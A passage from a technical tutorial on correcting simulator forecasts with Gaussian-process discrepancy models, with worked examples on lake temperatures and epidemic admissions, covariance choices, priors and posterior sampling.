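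The corrected emulator was more accurate than the raw simulator and the uncorrected emulator, and it was the most accurate method for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Beyond that, the climatological model had the lowest error. The team suspect that the weather forecasts driving the simulator are unreliable at those lead times. They also had less than three years of data, which is not much for learning how long-range errors change with the season.

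In one forecast, from 19 February 2023 at a depth of 1 metre, the correction reduced the root mean squared error over 30 days from 1.86 °C to 1.24 °C. For scale, Olsson et al. (2024) put the error of earlier process-based reservoir forecasts at 0.4 to 1.4 °C for 1 to 16 days ahead. The correction also narrowed the 90% interval from 5.14 °C to 2.23 °C, but the new interval contained fewer of the observations.

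Over the whole year, the raw simulator's 90% intervals contained far fewer than 90% of the observations. The corrected and uncorrected emulators had similar coverage, which reached 90% at some lead times and fell at longer ones. At 30 days, the corrected emulator's intervals were 2.2 °C wide, compared with 4.2 °C for the uncorrected emulator. On a logarithmic score, which rates accuracy and stated uncertainty together, the corrected emulator was best at lead times up to two weeks, except at one day, when the uncorrected emulator did better. Beyond two weeks, the corrected version without the recent temperature input scored best.

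The corrected intervals barely widened with lead time because the bias model used a single noise variance for all 30 days. This may explain both the loss at one day, where the intervals were probably too wide, and the falling coverage at longer lead times. *Improving the Predictability of the Madden-Julian Oscillation at Subseasonal Scales* (2025) addresses the same problem in forecasts of a slow-moving pattern of tropical weather. Its Gaussian process also gave variances that did not depend on lead time, so the researchers rescaled them at each lead time to match the errors in a separate validation set.

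The results also depended strongly on depth. Below 3 metres, every method that used the simulator was more accurate than the climatological model. From 1 to 3 metres, where the water responds more to the weather, the climatological model was the most accurate. The corrected emulator's coverage rose to 90% at 6 metres and was 80% at 9 metres, where the other methods' coverage was only 20% to 65%.

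The correction had roughly the right seasonal pattern, but it underestimated the bias in the first half of the year and overestimated it in the second. In a forecast from mid-September, it made the surface temperature predictions worse beyond 15 days. A correction trained on more than three summers might avoid some of these errors.

The comparison did not include a system that updates the simulator itself with recent sensor readings, although Thomas et al. (2020) had already built one, FLARE, for the same reservoir. At six other US lakes, forecasts from a simulator updated this way had an error of 0.60 °C at one day and 2.17 °C at 35 days, and *Near-term forecasts of NEON lakes* reports that they beat a simple baseline up to 35 days ahead. The lakes and baselines differ, so these figures don't show which approach is better. They also don't show how much the correction would improve forecasts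 from a simulator that already starts from the latest measurements.

### Counts, logarithms and other scales

The lake study added its correction in degrees, which works for temperatures. Adding a correction to a count can give an impossible forecast, because counts cannot be negative. In the admissions example, a correction of −12.8 lowers a forecast of 150 to 137.2. If the epidemic had faded and the simulator forecast 15, the same correction would give 2.2. With a standard deviation of 14, about 44% of the distribution would lie below zero. Replacing the negative values with zero would raise the average forecast and undo part of the correction.

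On a logarithmic scale, as in the Tomsk example, the correction multiplies the forecast instead. Last week's residual becomes log(140/160) = −0.134. The same weight of 0.64 gives a correction of −0.085, which multiplies the simulator's output by 0.918. A forecast of 150 becomes 137.7 and a forecast of 15 becomes 13.8. The two scales give similar corrected forecasts at the current level of admissions but very different ones when admissions are low.

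Logarithms work especially well for errors in growth rates. The excess growth of 0.02 per day gives residuals of −0.14 at 7 days and −0.28 at 14 days, whether the simulator forecasts 100 cases or 10,000. In raw counts, the 14-day residual would be a hundred times larger in the larger outbreak, and a Gaussian process with one amplitude could not describe the errors in both.

Low counts are harder to handle. Zero has no logarithm, so the forecaster has to add a small constant to every count or model the counts directly, for example as Poisson counts with mean f × exp(δ). Low counts also vary more by chance relative to their mean. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is 50% of the mean when the mean is 4, and 5% when it is 400. A single noise variance on the logarithmic scale would therefore give too much weight to weeks with low counts.

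Working on the log scale also makes the corrected forecast's mean higher than its median. If the logarithmic correction is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the median of the corrected forecast equals the simulator's forecast, but the mean is exp(0.5²/2) times as large, or 13% higher. The difference matters most at long lead times, where the predicted correction has faded and the uncertainty is greatest.

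Nioche, Tanskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformed Gaussian Processes for Characterizing a Model's Discrepancy*, treat these choices as cases of one formula:

corrected model = T(T⁻¹(f) + g).

Here f is the output of the fitted model, g is a Gaussian process and T is a transformation. If T leaves its input unchanged, the correction is additive. If T is the exponential function, the correction is multiplicative and the result stays positive. If T is the sigmoid function, T(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the result stays between 0 and 1, which would suit a simulator of the share of hospital beds in use. For example, a correction of 0.5 on the transformed scale raises a forecast of 50% to 62% but a forecast of 95% only to 97%.

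They also require the corrected model to equal the original on average before training on any residuals. An additive correction meets this requirement if the Gaussian process has mean zero. With an exponential correction, the mean must be minus half the variance, which removes the 13% excess in the example above. Other transformations need an approximate adjustment.

Nioche and colleagues fit the model first, then fit the discrepancy and use it to find where the model goes wrong. They don't test forecasts. Their first case uses 600 simulated heights of children and young adults, based on Finnish growth statistics. With an additive correction, the average discrepancy was 7.8 cm for a straight line, 3.6 cm for a logistic curve and less than 0.001 cm for an established growth model. The correction curves showed the ages at which the two simpler models failed.

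The second case concerns choices between lotteries. The model has a utility function, which describes how much a person values each reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With artificial data, the researchers knew the true function and could check whether the method recovered it. They first gave it the correct model, so the right answer was no discrepancy:

| Transformation | Average discrepancy found | Average width of 95% interval |
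|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Exponential | 0.077 | 0.374 |
| None (additive) | 0.158 | 0.778 |

The additive version therefore estimated a sizeable discrepancy where none existed, with intervals that covered most of the possible range. The researchers then gave the method a wrong model, a straight-line utility function. The additive correction was closest to the truth on average, with an error of 0.020, compared with 0.059 for the sigmoid and 0.272 for the exponential. But its intervals were 0.847 wide, compared with 0.119 for the sigmoid, so a user who didn't know the truth could have concluded very little from it.

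They then applied the sigmoid version to 125 real people, who had each made 325 choices. For some, the standard utility function needed almost no correction, while for one person the average discrepancy was 0.295. For another person, the interval was 0.895 wide, so they could not tell from the data how the model was wrong. They suggest treating such a wide interval as a warning, but they have no theoretical guarantee that the method will reliably find the discrepancy.

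## How the covariance function projects growth errors and weekly cycles

Between two past residuals, the data constrain the correction, so most covariance functions give similar results. After the last residual, the choice of covariance function controls whether the correction fades, stays constant, keeps growing or repeats a cycle. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that this choice "determines almost all the generalization properties" of the model.

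The table gives the main forms of the covariance function. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) derives their properties in detail. In the table, d is the time between dates t and t′, a is the amplitude and ℓ is the length-scale.

| Covariance function | Formula | Correction as lead time grows |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | a² exp(−d²/2ℓ²) | Follows the recent trend briefly, then returns to zero |
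| Matérn 3/2 | a² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ) | Returns to zero, with less of the recent trend |
| Exponential (Ornstein–Uhlenbeck) | a² exp(−d/ℓ) | Starts returning to zero at once |
| Random walk | s² min(t, t′) | Stays at its last level |
| Linear | b² + v² (t − c)(t′ − c) | Continues along a straight line |
| Periodic | a² exp(−2 sin²(πd/p)/ℓ²) | Repeats a cycle of length p |

For the random walk, t is the number of days since a date when the discrepancy was zero, and s² is the variance added each day. For the linear form, v is the standard deviation of the slope, and b is the standard deviation of the line's height at date c.

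Matérn 3/2 belongs to a family whose parameter ν controls smoothness. Setting ν to 1/2 gives the exponential form, and letting it grow without limit gives the squared exponential. Another common choice is ν = 5/2, with the formula a² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ). Rasmussen and Williams mention Michael Stein's argument that the squared exponential is too smooth for many physical processes. They also think it would be hard to distinguish between values of ν above 7/2 using a few noisy observations.

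When the residuals have no noise, two of the results in the table follow almost immediately from the prediction formula. Under the random walk, a past discrepancy at tᵢ has covariance s²tᵢ with both the target discrepancy and the latest one. The target therefore gets the same prediction as the latest discrepancy, which is the latest residual. Under the exponential form, each past discrepancy's covariance with a target h days ahead is exp(−h/ℓ) times its covariance with the latest discrepancy, so the prediction is the latest residual multiplied by exp(−h/ℓ).

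Older residuals have no effect in either case, even if the residuals have been falling steadily for two weeks. The rougher covariance function in the earlier admissions example was exponential, with correlations of 0.8 at one week and 0.64 at two. It gave the older residual some weight only because the latest residual contained noise.

### A missed change in growth

Suppose an epidemic simulator has hospital admissions growing by 5% per day, but actual growth fell to 2% ten days ago. On the log scale, the residual has fallen by 0.03 per day since then and is now 10 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.30. The simulator projects 141 admissions for today and 200 for 7 days from now, but hospitals counted 104 today.

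If the slowdown lasts, the log residual will reach −0.30 − 7 × 0.03 = −0.51, and the true number will be 200 × exp(−0.51) = 120. If growth returns to 5% today, the residual will stay at −0.30, and the true number will be 200 × exp(−0.30) = 148.

A linear covariance function fitted to the last ten days extends the line to −0.51, which gives a forecast of 200 × exp(−0.51) = 120. A zero-mean Gaussian process with an exponential covariance function and a 10-day scale gives a correction of exp(−7/10) × (−0.30) = −0.149 and a forecast of 200 × exp(−0.149) = 172. If the slowdown lasts, the linear forecast is right and the exponential forecast is 52 too high. If growth returns to 5%, the linear forecast is 28 too low and the exponential forecast is 24 too high.

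The forecast of 172 also requires admissions to grow from 104 by 7.2% per day for a week, faster than they grew before the slowdown. The log residual can return to zero only if the real epidemic grows faster than the simulated one until it catches up, and a missed slowdown gives no reason to expect that. Assuming a return to zero makes more sense for errors with a temporary cause, such as a few days of delayed reports.

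The exponential form's interval is more useful here than its central forecast because it contains both possible outcomes. With an amplitude of 0.3, the standard deviation of the log correction at 7 days is 0.3 × √(1 − 0.497²) = 0.26, which gives a 95% interval of 103 to 287.

Smoother covariance functions also use the residual's slope. Given today's residual of −0.30 and its slope of −0.03 per day, the squared exponential predicts

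exp(−h²/2ℓ²) × (−0.30 − 0.03h).

This is the straight line multiplied by a factor that fades. With a 10-day length-scale, the correction at 7 days is 0.783 × (−0.51) = −0.40. For Matérn 3/2, the prediction is

exp(−λh) × [(1 + λh)(−0.30) + h(−0.03)], with λ = √3/ℓ,

which gives −0.26 at 7 days.

The modeller can also let the error in the growth rate fade while keeping the error already accumulated in the level. *Gaussian process latent terms*, in the documentation of the epidemic modelling package Epinowcast, calls this kind of construction integrating the process. The Gaussian process describes the daily changes, and the modeller adds them up. The package does this for quantities such as the growth rate, but the method also works for a log residual. If the growth error of −0.03 decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 days, the current residual of −0.30 becomes −0.30 − 0.03 × 10 ×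 (1 − 0.497) = −0.45 in 7 days.

| Covariance function | Log correction at 7 days | Forecast at 7 days | Log correction at 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −0.15 | 172 | −0.02 |
| Matérn 3/2 | −0.26 | 154 | −0.02 |
| Random walk | −0.30 | 148 | −0.30 |
| Squared exponential | −0.40 | 134 | −0.02 |
| Exponential on the growth error, integrated | −0.45 | 127 | −0.58 |
| Linear | −0.51 | 120 | −1.14 |

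The random walk correction is right if growth returns to 5% today. The linear correction cuts the simulator's 28-day forecast by 68%, which is right only if growth stays at 2% for another four weeks.

*Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon, 2020) gives a rule of thumb, which Duvenaud shares, that the squared exponential cannot extrapolate more than about one length-scale beyond the data. In this example the correction lasts somewhat longer. It is largest after about six days, and is −0.36 at one length-scale, −0.12 at two and −0.01 at three.

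A linear covariance function models the error as a straight line, which can't fit the whole record because the residuals were zero before growth changed. A line fitted to the last 21 days instead of the last ten puts today's residual at −0.23 and forecasts 143. The linear function also understates uncertainty, because two noise-free residuals determine a line completely and the calculated variance is then zero at every lead time. Adding a random-walk or exponential term lets the error deviate from a straight line.

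A sudden change in growth produces a kink in the log residual. Duvenaud warns that fitting a squared exponential to data with a kink tends to produce either a very short length-scale or a curve that oscillates around the data. With a very short length-scale, the correction would disappear within a few days, however long the slowdown lasted.

The forecaster cannot tell from the last ten residuals whether people will keep avoiding contact. Errors from earlier epidemic waves might help, because they show how long similar slowdowns lasted. In *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026) consider most standard covariance functions poorly suited to extrapolation, and estimate the mean and covariance from past series instead. When the past series are complete, they calculate the covariance between two times by multiplying each series' deviations from the mean at those times,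 then averaging the products over all the series. On atmospheric climate data, this method's error was 21% lower than that of a covariance function designed by an expert.

For error correction, each series could be the error curve from one past wave, so the method could learn, for example, that growth errors usually persist for three weeks and then fade. It needs many waves, because with only five and nothing added to the estimated covariance, every predicted correction is a weighted mix of the same five curves. Lin and colleagues combine the estimate with a standard covariance function, which dominates far from the past data and keeps the uncertainty there from becoming too small.

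### A weekly cycle that can change

A periodic covariance function with p = 7 repeats the same weekly pattern forever. But reporting habits change, for example when a laboratory starts to process tests on Sundays. Multiplying the periodic form by a slowly decaying one allows for this:

k = a² exp(−2 sin²(πd/7)/ℓₚ²) × exp(−d²/2ℓ_d²).

The first factor makes residuals from the same weekday resemble each other, and ℓₚ controls how similar neighbouring weekdays are. The second factor weakens this resemblance over a timescale ℓ_d. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, uses the same product to model a yearly cycle.

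When ℓ_d is 28 days, the correlation between Sunday effects is 0.97 for Sundays one week apart and 0.61 for Sundays four weeks apart. Given a single noise-free Sunday residual of −0.40, this term predicts −0.39 one week later and −0.24 four weeks later.

With ℓₚ = 1, the periodic factor gives a correlation of 0.69 between neighbouring days of the week and 0.15 between days three apart. Because all the correlations are positive, the seven daily effects tend to be high or low together, and their average has 47% of the variance of a single day's effect. The weekly term can therefore absorb part of an error that affects every day equally and so belongs in the trend. Subtracting 0.47 from the periodic factor before multiplying makes the seven effects of a fixed cycle sum to zero.

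Two weeks of residuals contain each weekday twice. Suppose both Sundays are 0.40 below the other days on the log scale, and chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.10 per day. Averaging the two Sundays reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, so the dip is very probably real. Two weeks are also enough to distinguish a steady trend from a fixed weekly cycle. A growth error of −0.03 per day makes each residual 0.21 lower than the one from the same weekday a week earlier, whereas a fixed cycle shifts both by the same amount.

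But two weeks of data provide very little information about how long the pattern will last. Matching weekdays are seven days apart, and at that distance the correlation is 0.97 if ℓ_d is 28 days and 0.99 if it is 56. Noise would hide such a small difference, so the prior on ℓ_d largely determines how fast the cycle fades in the forecast. Exceptional days can also distort the estimated pattern. If one of the two Mondays was a public holiday and its residual was 0.50 lower than usual, the average Monday effect is 0.25 too low, and the correction carries this error into the following Mondays.

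A better fit to past data does not guarantee better predictions. Kitagawa (2026), in *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series*, fitted several covariance functions to 70 years of sunspot numbers, which follow a cycle of about 11 years, and tested them on the remaining years. Every version with a periodic term fitted the 70 years better than the squared exponential alone but predicted the other years worse, with test log-likelihoods between −112 and −165, compared with −86 for the squared exponential. For seasonal sales data from hardware wholesalers, however, removing the periodic term from a three-part model made predictions much worse, lowering the test log-likelihood from 73 to −25. Both tests used points scattered among the training data, so they measured how well the models filled gaps. In a forecast, the squared exponential would have no later observations to constrain it over the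 next cycle, so its advantage on the sunspots might well disappear.

### Fixed and drifting weekday factors

The simplest alternative is one factor for each day of the week. *Data-driven prediction of COVID-19 cases in Germany for decision making* (Refisch, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) used such factors in an epidemic simulator that produced daily forecasts up to three weeks ahead. The paper attributed the weekly pattern mainly to weekend reporting delays rather than to changes in infection. The expected count on a given day was the simulated number of new cases multiplied by the share of cases that the authorities detect and by the factor for that day of the week.

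The factors had to sum to seven so that they moved cases between days without materially changing the weekly total. This left six free numbers, which the researchers wrote as the amplitudes and phases of three waves. Setting the amplitudes to zero removed the cycle and left the underlying curve.

A forecaster can use the same factors in post-processing by estimating one log effect per weekday from the residuals. The effects should preserve the weekly total, but making them sum to zero on the log scale doesn't quite do this. If the Sunday effect is −0.6 and the other six are +0.1, the total rises by 2.6%. Dividing the seven factors by their average removes this increase.

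Fixed factors are the limiting case of the weekly covariance function in which the cycle never fades. On daily data, a periodic Gaussian process is a prior on seven numbers, so it differs from fixed factors in what it assumes about those numbers. It pulls each effect towards zero and, unless ℓₚ is short, towards its neighbours. The pull towards zero helps when there are only two weeks of data, but the pull towards neighbours is doubtful for reporting because counts can change abruptly between Friday and Saturday. Refisch and colleagues' six numbers can represent any weekly pattern.

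They also had more than a year of data, so they could estimate each day's factor from over 50 examples. With that many examples, the main risk is that the weekly pattern has changed. If the Sunday factor was 0.5 for the first six months and 0.8 for the next six, a single fitted factor would be about 0.65, and forecasts for the coming Sundays would be 19% too low. The decaying covariance function would mostly avoid this error because it gives recent Sundays more weight.

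*Learning from the past* (Morel, Morel and Alvarez, 2023), which uses COVID-19 data from 61 countries and regions, gives every day its own factor but penalizes the squared difference between each factor and the one seven days earlier. A separate random walk for each weekday, with one step per week, would give the same penalty. The factors can drift, and the forecast repeats the latest seven unchanged. This is probably the best default for reporting habits, because an established Sunday dip may change, but there is little reason to expect it to disappear as the lead time grows.

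The German simulator also had to project growth. It let the infection rate vary over the past but held it at its latest value in the forecast. If the fitted rate already reflects a slowdown, holding it constant continues the current growth, much as a linear correction does for a simulator that missed the slowdown. Refisch and colleagues held the rate constant because they saw no basis for a more specific assumption, and they limited the forecasts to three weeks partly for the same reason.

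### Splitting the correction into trend and weekly parts

A daily forecast may need a correction for growth and another for the weekday. If the discrepancy is the sum of two independent Gaussian processes, δ₁ for the trend and δ₂ for the weekly cycle, its covariance function is k₁ + k₂. The covariances between the target and the past residuals then split in the same way, and so does the predicted correction:

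mean = k₁∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r + k₂∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r.

The first part corrects the trend and the second corrects the weekly cycle. Both contain the full matrix K, which includes the covariances of both terms, so each part allows for the other explaining some of the same residuals.

For example, let last Sunday's log residual be −0.48. Give the trend a variance of 0.09, the weekly term 0.06 and the noise 0.01. The residual then has a variance of 0.16, and the formula divides it in proportion: −0.27 to the trend, −0.18 to the weekly cycle and −0.03 to noise. Let the trend be exponential with a 10-day scale, and the weekly term have ℓₚ = 1 and ℓ_d = 28 days, without the subtraction described above. The corrections are then:

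| Target | Trend | Weekly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 3 days later | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Sunday, 7 days later | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.31 |

The correction is larger for Sunday, although Sunday is further away. To forecast the underlying trend, the forecaster can use the first part alone.

The trend error and the weekly effect are each much less certain than their sum. In this example, the standard deviation for last Sunday is about 0.20 for the trend and 0.19 for the weekly effect, but only 0.10 for their sum. The residual shows fairly well how large the total error was, but a larger trend error with a smaller weekly effect would explain it equally well. With a single residual, the split depends entirely on the variances the forecaster assumed. Residuals from other weekdays help separate the two, because they include the trend error but not the Sunday dip.

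Bilancia, Vitale and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic causal modeling of the second outbreak of COVID-19 in Italy*, used such a sum to remove the weekly cycle from Italy's daily case counts, which fell at weekends and on Mondays because fewer people were tested. Their model had a smooth long-term trend, a short-term variation, a weekly term like the one above, and noise. The first two both had squared exponential covariance functions, so swapping their parameters would leave the likelihood unchanged. To prevent this swap, the researchers required the trend to have the larger amplitude. They then subtracted the estimated weekly term.

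They applied this directly to the counts, without a simulator, and standardized the counts instead of taking logarithms. Daily cases rose from about 100 after the first lockdown to almost 40,000 in November 2020, and a weekly term with one amplitude fits such a wide range poorly. As with growth errors, forecasters who use this decomposition for residuals should usually take logarithms first.

Leaving out the weekly term can also worsen the trend correction. When Kitagawa removed the periodic term from the hardware sales model, the fitted length-scale of the squared exponential fell from 7.8 time steps to 1.9, because the squared exponential then had to fit the seasonal swings as well. In an epidemic forecast, a similar drop would make the correction for a missed slowdown fade within days. Refisch and colleagues note that an uncorrected weekday effect also leaves correlated residuals, which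 a model with independent noise cannot represent.

Only sums split in this way, and the weekly term is a product. Kitagawa explains that the factors of a product do not generally correspond to separate processes that add up to the whole. The forecaster can separate the weekly correction from the trend, but cannot divide it further into a permanent cycle and its decay. To estimate a permanent cycle separately, the forecaster can add a purely periodic term to the decaying one, though telling the two apart would take many weeks of data.

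## Priors and posterior sampling

In the worked examples so far, the amplitude, length-scale and noise variance were known. In practice a forecaster has to estimate them, often from one short series of residuals, so the choice of priors can greatly change the forecast.

### What a short series leaves undecided

Kennedy and O'Hagan gave the discrepancy a linear mean, Sung and Tuo use an unknown constant, and forecasters usually choose zero. A nonzero mean stays in the forecast at every lead time, because the correction fades towards the mean. A short series contains little information about the mean. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.8 under the exponential covariance function, 12 weekly discrepancies give as much information about the mean as about 2.2 independent ones. With an amplitude of 20, the estimate has a standard error of 13 admissions even without noise. On the log scale,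 a constant mean also has the same effect as a reporting rate, since both multiply the simulator's output. Zero is therefore the safer choice unless earlier seasons show errors in a consistent direction.

The amplitude and length-scale can compensate for each other. Take two exponential covariance functions, one with an amplitude of 20 and a length-scale of 5 weeks, the other with 40 and 20 weeks. The discrepancy's change from one week to the next has a standard deviation of 12.0 under the first and 12.5 under the second, so a short record looks much the same under both. If the first is correct, 12 noise-free weekly residuals typically favour it by a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. Yet the forecasts soon diverge. After a latest residual of −30, the corrections and their standard deviations are:

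| Amplitude and length-scale | 1 week ahead | 8 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 5 weeks | −25 ± 11 | −6 ± 20 |
| 40, 20 weeks | −29 ± 12 | −20 ± 30 |

Unknown calibration parameters add to the problem. According to mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation of an emulation package, some parameter values often fit with a small discrepancy variance and low correlation, and others with a large variance and high correlation. The likelihood can then have several peaks, and a sampler that starts near one may take a very long time to reach another.

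Epinowcast gives the amplitude a half-normal prior, which allows values close to zero and makes very large ones unlikely. Its documentation describes this prior as the one that matters most in practice and recommends tightening it if the Gaussian process and the rest of the model can explain the same variation.

The length-scale needs limits at both ends. If it is much shorter than the gap between observations, the discrepancy is indistinguishable from noise. If it is longer than the record, different values fit the data almost equally well. *Efficient treatment of model discrepancy by Gaussian Processes* (Wutzler, 2018) uses a gamma prior with a mean of one third of the record's length and rejects any value above the full length. Epinowcast uses a lognormal prior, which discourages both extremes without a hard limit. A lognormal prior with a median of three weeks and a standard deviation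 of 0.5 on the log scale puts 95% of the probability between 1.1 and 8.0 weeks.

The noise variance is easiest to estimate from repeated measurements under the same conditions. The mogp-emulator documentation gives a spot-welding example with ten welds at each of 12 settings. An epidemic forecaster has only one count per week, so needs outside information to estimate the variance. A Poisson count with a mean of 150 has a standard deviation of about 12 from chance alone, and reporting errors add to that. Wutzler treats the noise variance as known. In a forest example, the noise grew with the size of the measured flux, and Wutzler calculated its variance from the simulator's output instead of the observation. Using the observation would give a measurement that was low by chance a small variance and too much weight, and the same applies to counts.

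A uniform prior over a finite range is a common choice for θ. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* suggests putting somewhat more probability near a default value so that the posterior doesn't pile up at the edges. When the series is short, the Gaussian process can make up for almost any error in θ, so the posterior may be not much narrower than the prior. Clinical data on how long people stay infectious are therefore worth including in an epidemic simulator's priors. Priors that restrict the shape of δ can also help.

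### Where a defensible amplitude can come from

Expert judgement is one source of priors. The mogp-emulator documentation describes a study of galaxy formation in which cosmologists specified an overall discrepancy variance, a correlation between outputs for galaxies of similar age, and a lower correlation between young and old galaxies. The cosmologists first gave single values and later gave ranges. The study had only 11 observations, too few to correct a poor judgement.

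Past seasons can also inform the prior on the size of the discrepancy. Suppose that after allowing for noise, the typical log discrepancy was 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40 in five earlier seasons. A lognormal distribution fitted to these values has a median of 0.25 and a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.51. The prior should be somewhat wider than that, because five seasons is a small sample and the next season may be unlike any of them.

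The forecaster can also experiment on the simulator. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, distinguish internal discrepancy, which such experiments can measure, from external discrepancy, which they cannot. To measure internal discrepancy, the forecaster relaxes the simulator's simplifications, for example by letting a constant rate drift, varying the starting conditions or using a finer solver grid. The size of each change should reflect the forecaster's uncertainty. Many runs at the same θ then give a bias and variance for each output and a correlation between any two. The forecaster repeats this for other plausible values of θ and, if the results differ, fits an emulator to them. External discrepancy includes mechanisms that nobody has thought of, so its size remains a matter of judgement.

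If the growth rate varies across runs of an epidemic simulator with a standard deviation of 0.02 per day around its fitted value, the log errors have a standard deviation of 0.14 at 7 days and 0.28 at 14. The covariances from these runs, plus a term for external discrepancy, can replace the covariance function in the prediction formulas. The forecaster then doesn't have to choose a length-scale, and the errors can grow with lead time.

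Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a simulator of predators and prey, whose populations rise and fall in cycles. The artificial observations came from a more complex model with random events, different starting populations and slowly changing rates. They kept 60 of 750 parameter settings, using only data up to the first peak and a deliberately cautious discrepancy of 15% of the simulator's output. They then ran the simulator 200 times at each of the 60 settings, varying the starting populations and rates, and added 2% for external discrepancy. The total discrepancy was well below 15%. Starting populations caused most of it early on, but changing rates sometimes caused more later.

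The runs also showed how errors at the first peak relate to errors at the second. For one parameter setting, the observed first peak was lower and slightly earlier than the simulated one. Using this error to update the forecast of the second peak moved the forecast closer to the truth and narrowed its uncertainty. The test was favourable because the experiments varied the same features in which the artificial world differed from the simulator, although they did not match that world exactly. The true starting populations were each 2.25 standard deviations from the assumed values.

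### The sampling algorithm for normal errors

Once the forecaster has chosen the priors, a Metropolis–Hastings sampler can draw from the posterior distribution of θ and the covariance settings:

1. Choose starting values for θ, the amplitude, the length-scale and the noise variance.

2. Propose new values by adding small random steps to the current ones. Taking the steps in the logarithms of the covariance settings keeps those settings positive, but the prior must then be a density for the logarithms.

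3. Run the simulator at the proposed θ for the n past dates and calculate the residuals r.

4. Build K + σ²I from the proposed settings and compute its Cholesky factor L, the lower-triangular matrix for which LLᵀ = K + σ²I. Solve Lz = r for z. The log-likelihood is

   −½ Σ zᵢ² − Σ log Lᵢᵢ − (n/2) log 2π.

5. Add the log prior. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, exp(new total − current total)). After a rejection, record the current values again.

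6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times, and discard the early samples, which still depend on the starting values.

7. For each retained sample, calculate the mean and covariance of δ at all the future dates, draw one curve, and add it to the simulator's forecast for that θ. To forecast measurements, add observation error as well.

The discrepancy δ first appears in step 7. The likelihood in step 4 already averages over all possible discrepancy curves, so the sampler doesn't need to explore them.

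Each zᵢ is the error in predicting one residual from the earlier ones, divided by that error's standard deviation. For the transmission rate that left residuals of −20 and −20, with a variance of 500 and a covariance of 320, z₁ = −20/√500 = −0.89. Given the first residual, the predicted second residual is −12.8, so the error is −7.2. The standard deviation of this error is 17.2, so z₂ = −0.42. The sum of squares is 0.98 for this rate and 2.50 for the rate that left −15 and +15. If the two rates have equal prior probability, the sampler accepts a proposed move from the first to the second with probability exp(−(2.50 − 0.98)/2) = 0.47, and always accepts the reverse move.

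### The cost of many observations

A Cholesky factorisation of an n × n matrix takes about n³/3 operations. For 100 daily residuals that is about 333,000 operations, so a computer that performs ten billion operations per second needs less than two seconds for 50,000 proposals, excluding simulator runs. For 5,000 residuals, each factorisation takes about four seconds, and 50,000 proposals take more than two days. With 3,000 sites and 100 days, the matrix has 300,000 rows and would take up 720 gigabytes.

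The Vecchia approximation from the lake study is one solution. Sung and Tuo also mention an eigenvalue approximation, which reduces computation to nearly order n², and variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation.

Wutzler's scheme predicts the discrepancy from the residuals at a limited number of supporting points, spaced about one and a half correlation lengths apart. If the correlation length is 30 days, 2,000 daily records need about 45 points. The sampler chooses new points, partly at random, whenever it proposes a new correlation length. Without the randomness, it could get stuck on a set of points that happened to fit unusually well.

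Metropolis steps update θ and the correlation length. A Gibbs step, which draws directly from a known distribution, updates the discrepancy variance. The scheme doesn't sample δ separately but recalculates its expected value, δ̂, for each proposal. It then scores the noise that remains and penalises large discrepancies:

−½ ‖r − δ̂‖²/σ² − ½ δ̂ᵀK⁻¹δ̂.

If every observation is a supporting point, this equals the quadratic term of the exact log-likelihood. In the one-residual example, δ̂ is −16, and 4²/100 + 16²/400 = 0.80, the same as 20²/500. But Wutzler's derivation cancels the determinant term by using the same covariance for δ before and after seeing the data. Losing that term doesn't affect comparisons between values of θ with the settings held fixed, but it does matter for the correlation length, because the term penalises short values.

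Wutzler tested the scheme on artificial data with 1,000 records of one quantity and 10 of another. The simulator had a deliberate error in the process behind the 1,000 records. Without a discrepancy term, the fit was overconfident, and the misfit appeared in the 10 records, where the simulator was correct. Adding a Gaussian process for each quantity moved most of the misfit to the 1,000 records and increased the uncertainty. An epidemic modeller who combines daily case counts with a few antibody surveys could face the same problem.

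The second test fitted 15 parameters of a forest carbon simulator to ten years of measurements. There were about 2,000 records each for carbon exchange and soil respiration, but only 10 for litterfall. The sampler moved slowly, especially in the correlation lengths, and Wutzler kept as few as one sample in 48. The discrepancy variance was less than 10% of the noise variance for every quantity, yet including the discrepancy widened the intervals for predictions up to 40 years ahead. Wutzler considers the wider intervals more realistic, but did not check them against later observations.

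### Count data

If the forecaster models low counts as Poisson with mean f × exp(δ), there is no exact formula for averaging over δ. The sampler therefore has to sample δ on every past date, which adds 100 unknowns for 100 days. A sampler that takes small random steps explores so many correlated unknowns very slowly.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves. It treats the current values as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Following the path requires the derivative of the log posterior with respect to every unknown, including θ, but many simulators can't supply derivatives of their output. Post-processing avoids this problem because θ is fixed and the simulator's output is treated as data.

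The sampler can still have difficulty moving between small and large amplitudes, because all 100 discrepancies must be close to zero when the amplitude is small. A remedy is to write δ = Lη, where LLᵀ = K, and sample η, whose elements have independent standard normal priors. The amplitude and length-scale then affect δ only through L.

This still requires a Cholesky factorisation at every step along the path. Epinowcast avoids it with a Hilbert-space approximation, which builds the discrepancy from m sine waves:

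δ(t) ≈ Σⱼ √S(ωⱼ) φⱼ(t) βⱼ.

The waves φⱼ have fixed frequencies ωⱼ, so the software calculates them once. The weights βⱼ have standard normal priors. The spectral density S gives the strength of each frequency under the chosen covariance function and is the only part that depends on the amplitude and length-scale. By default, m is 20% of the number of dates. For 100 days, the sum takes about 2,000 multiplications, compared with 333,000 operations for the factorisation.

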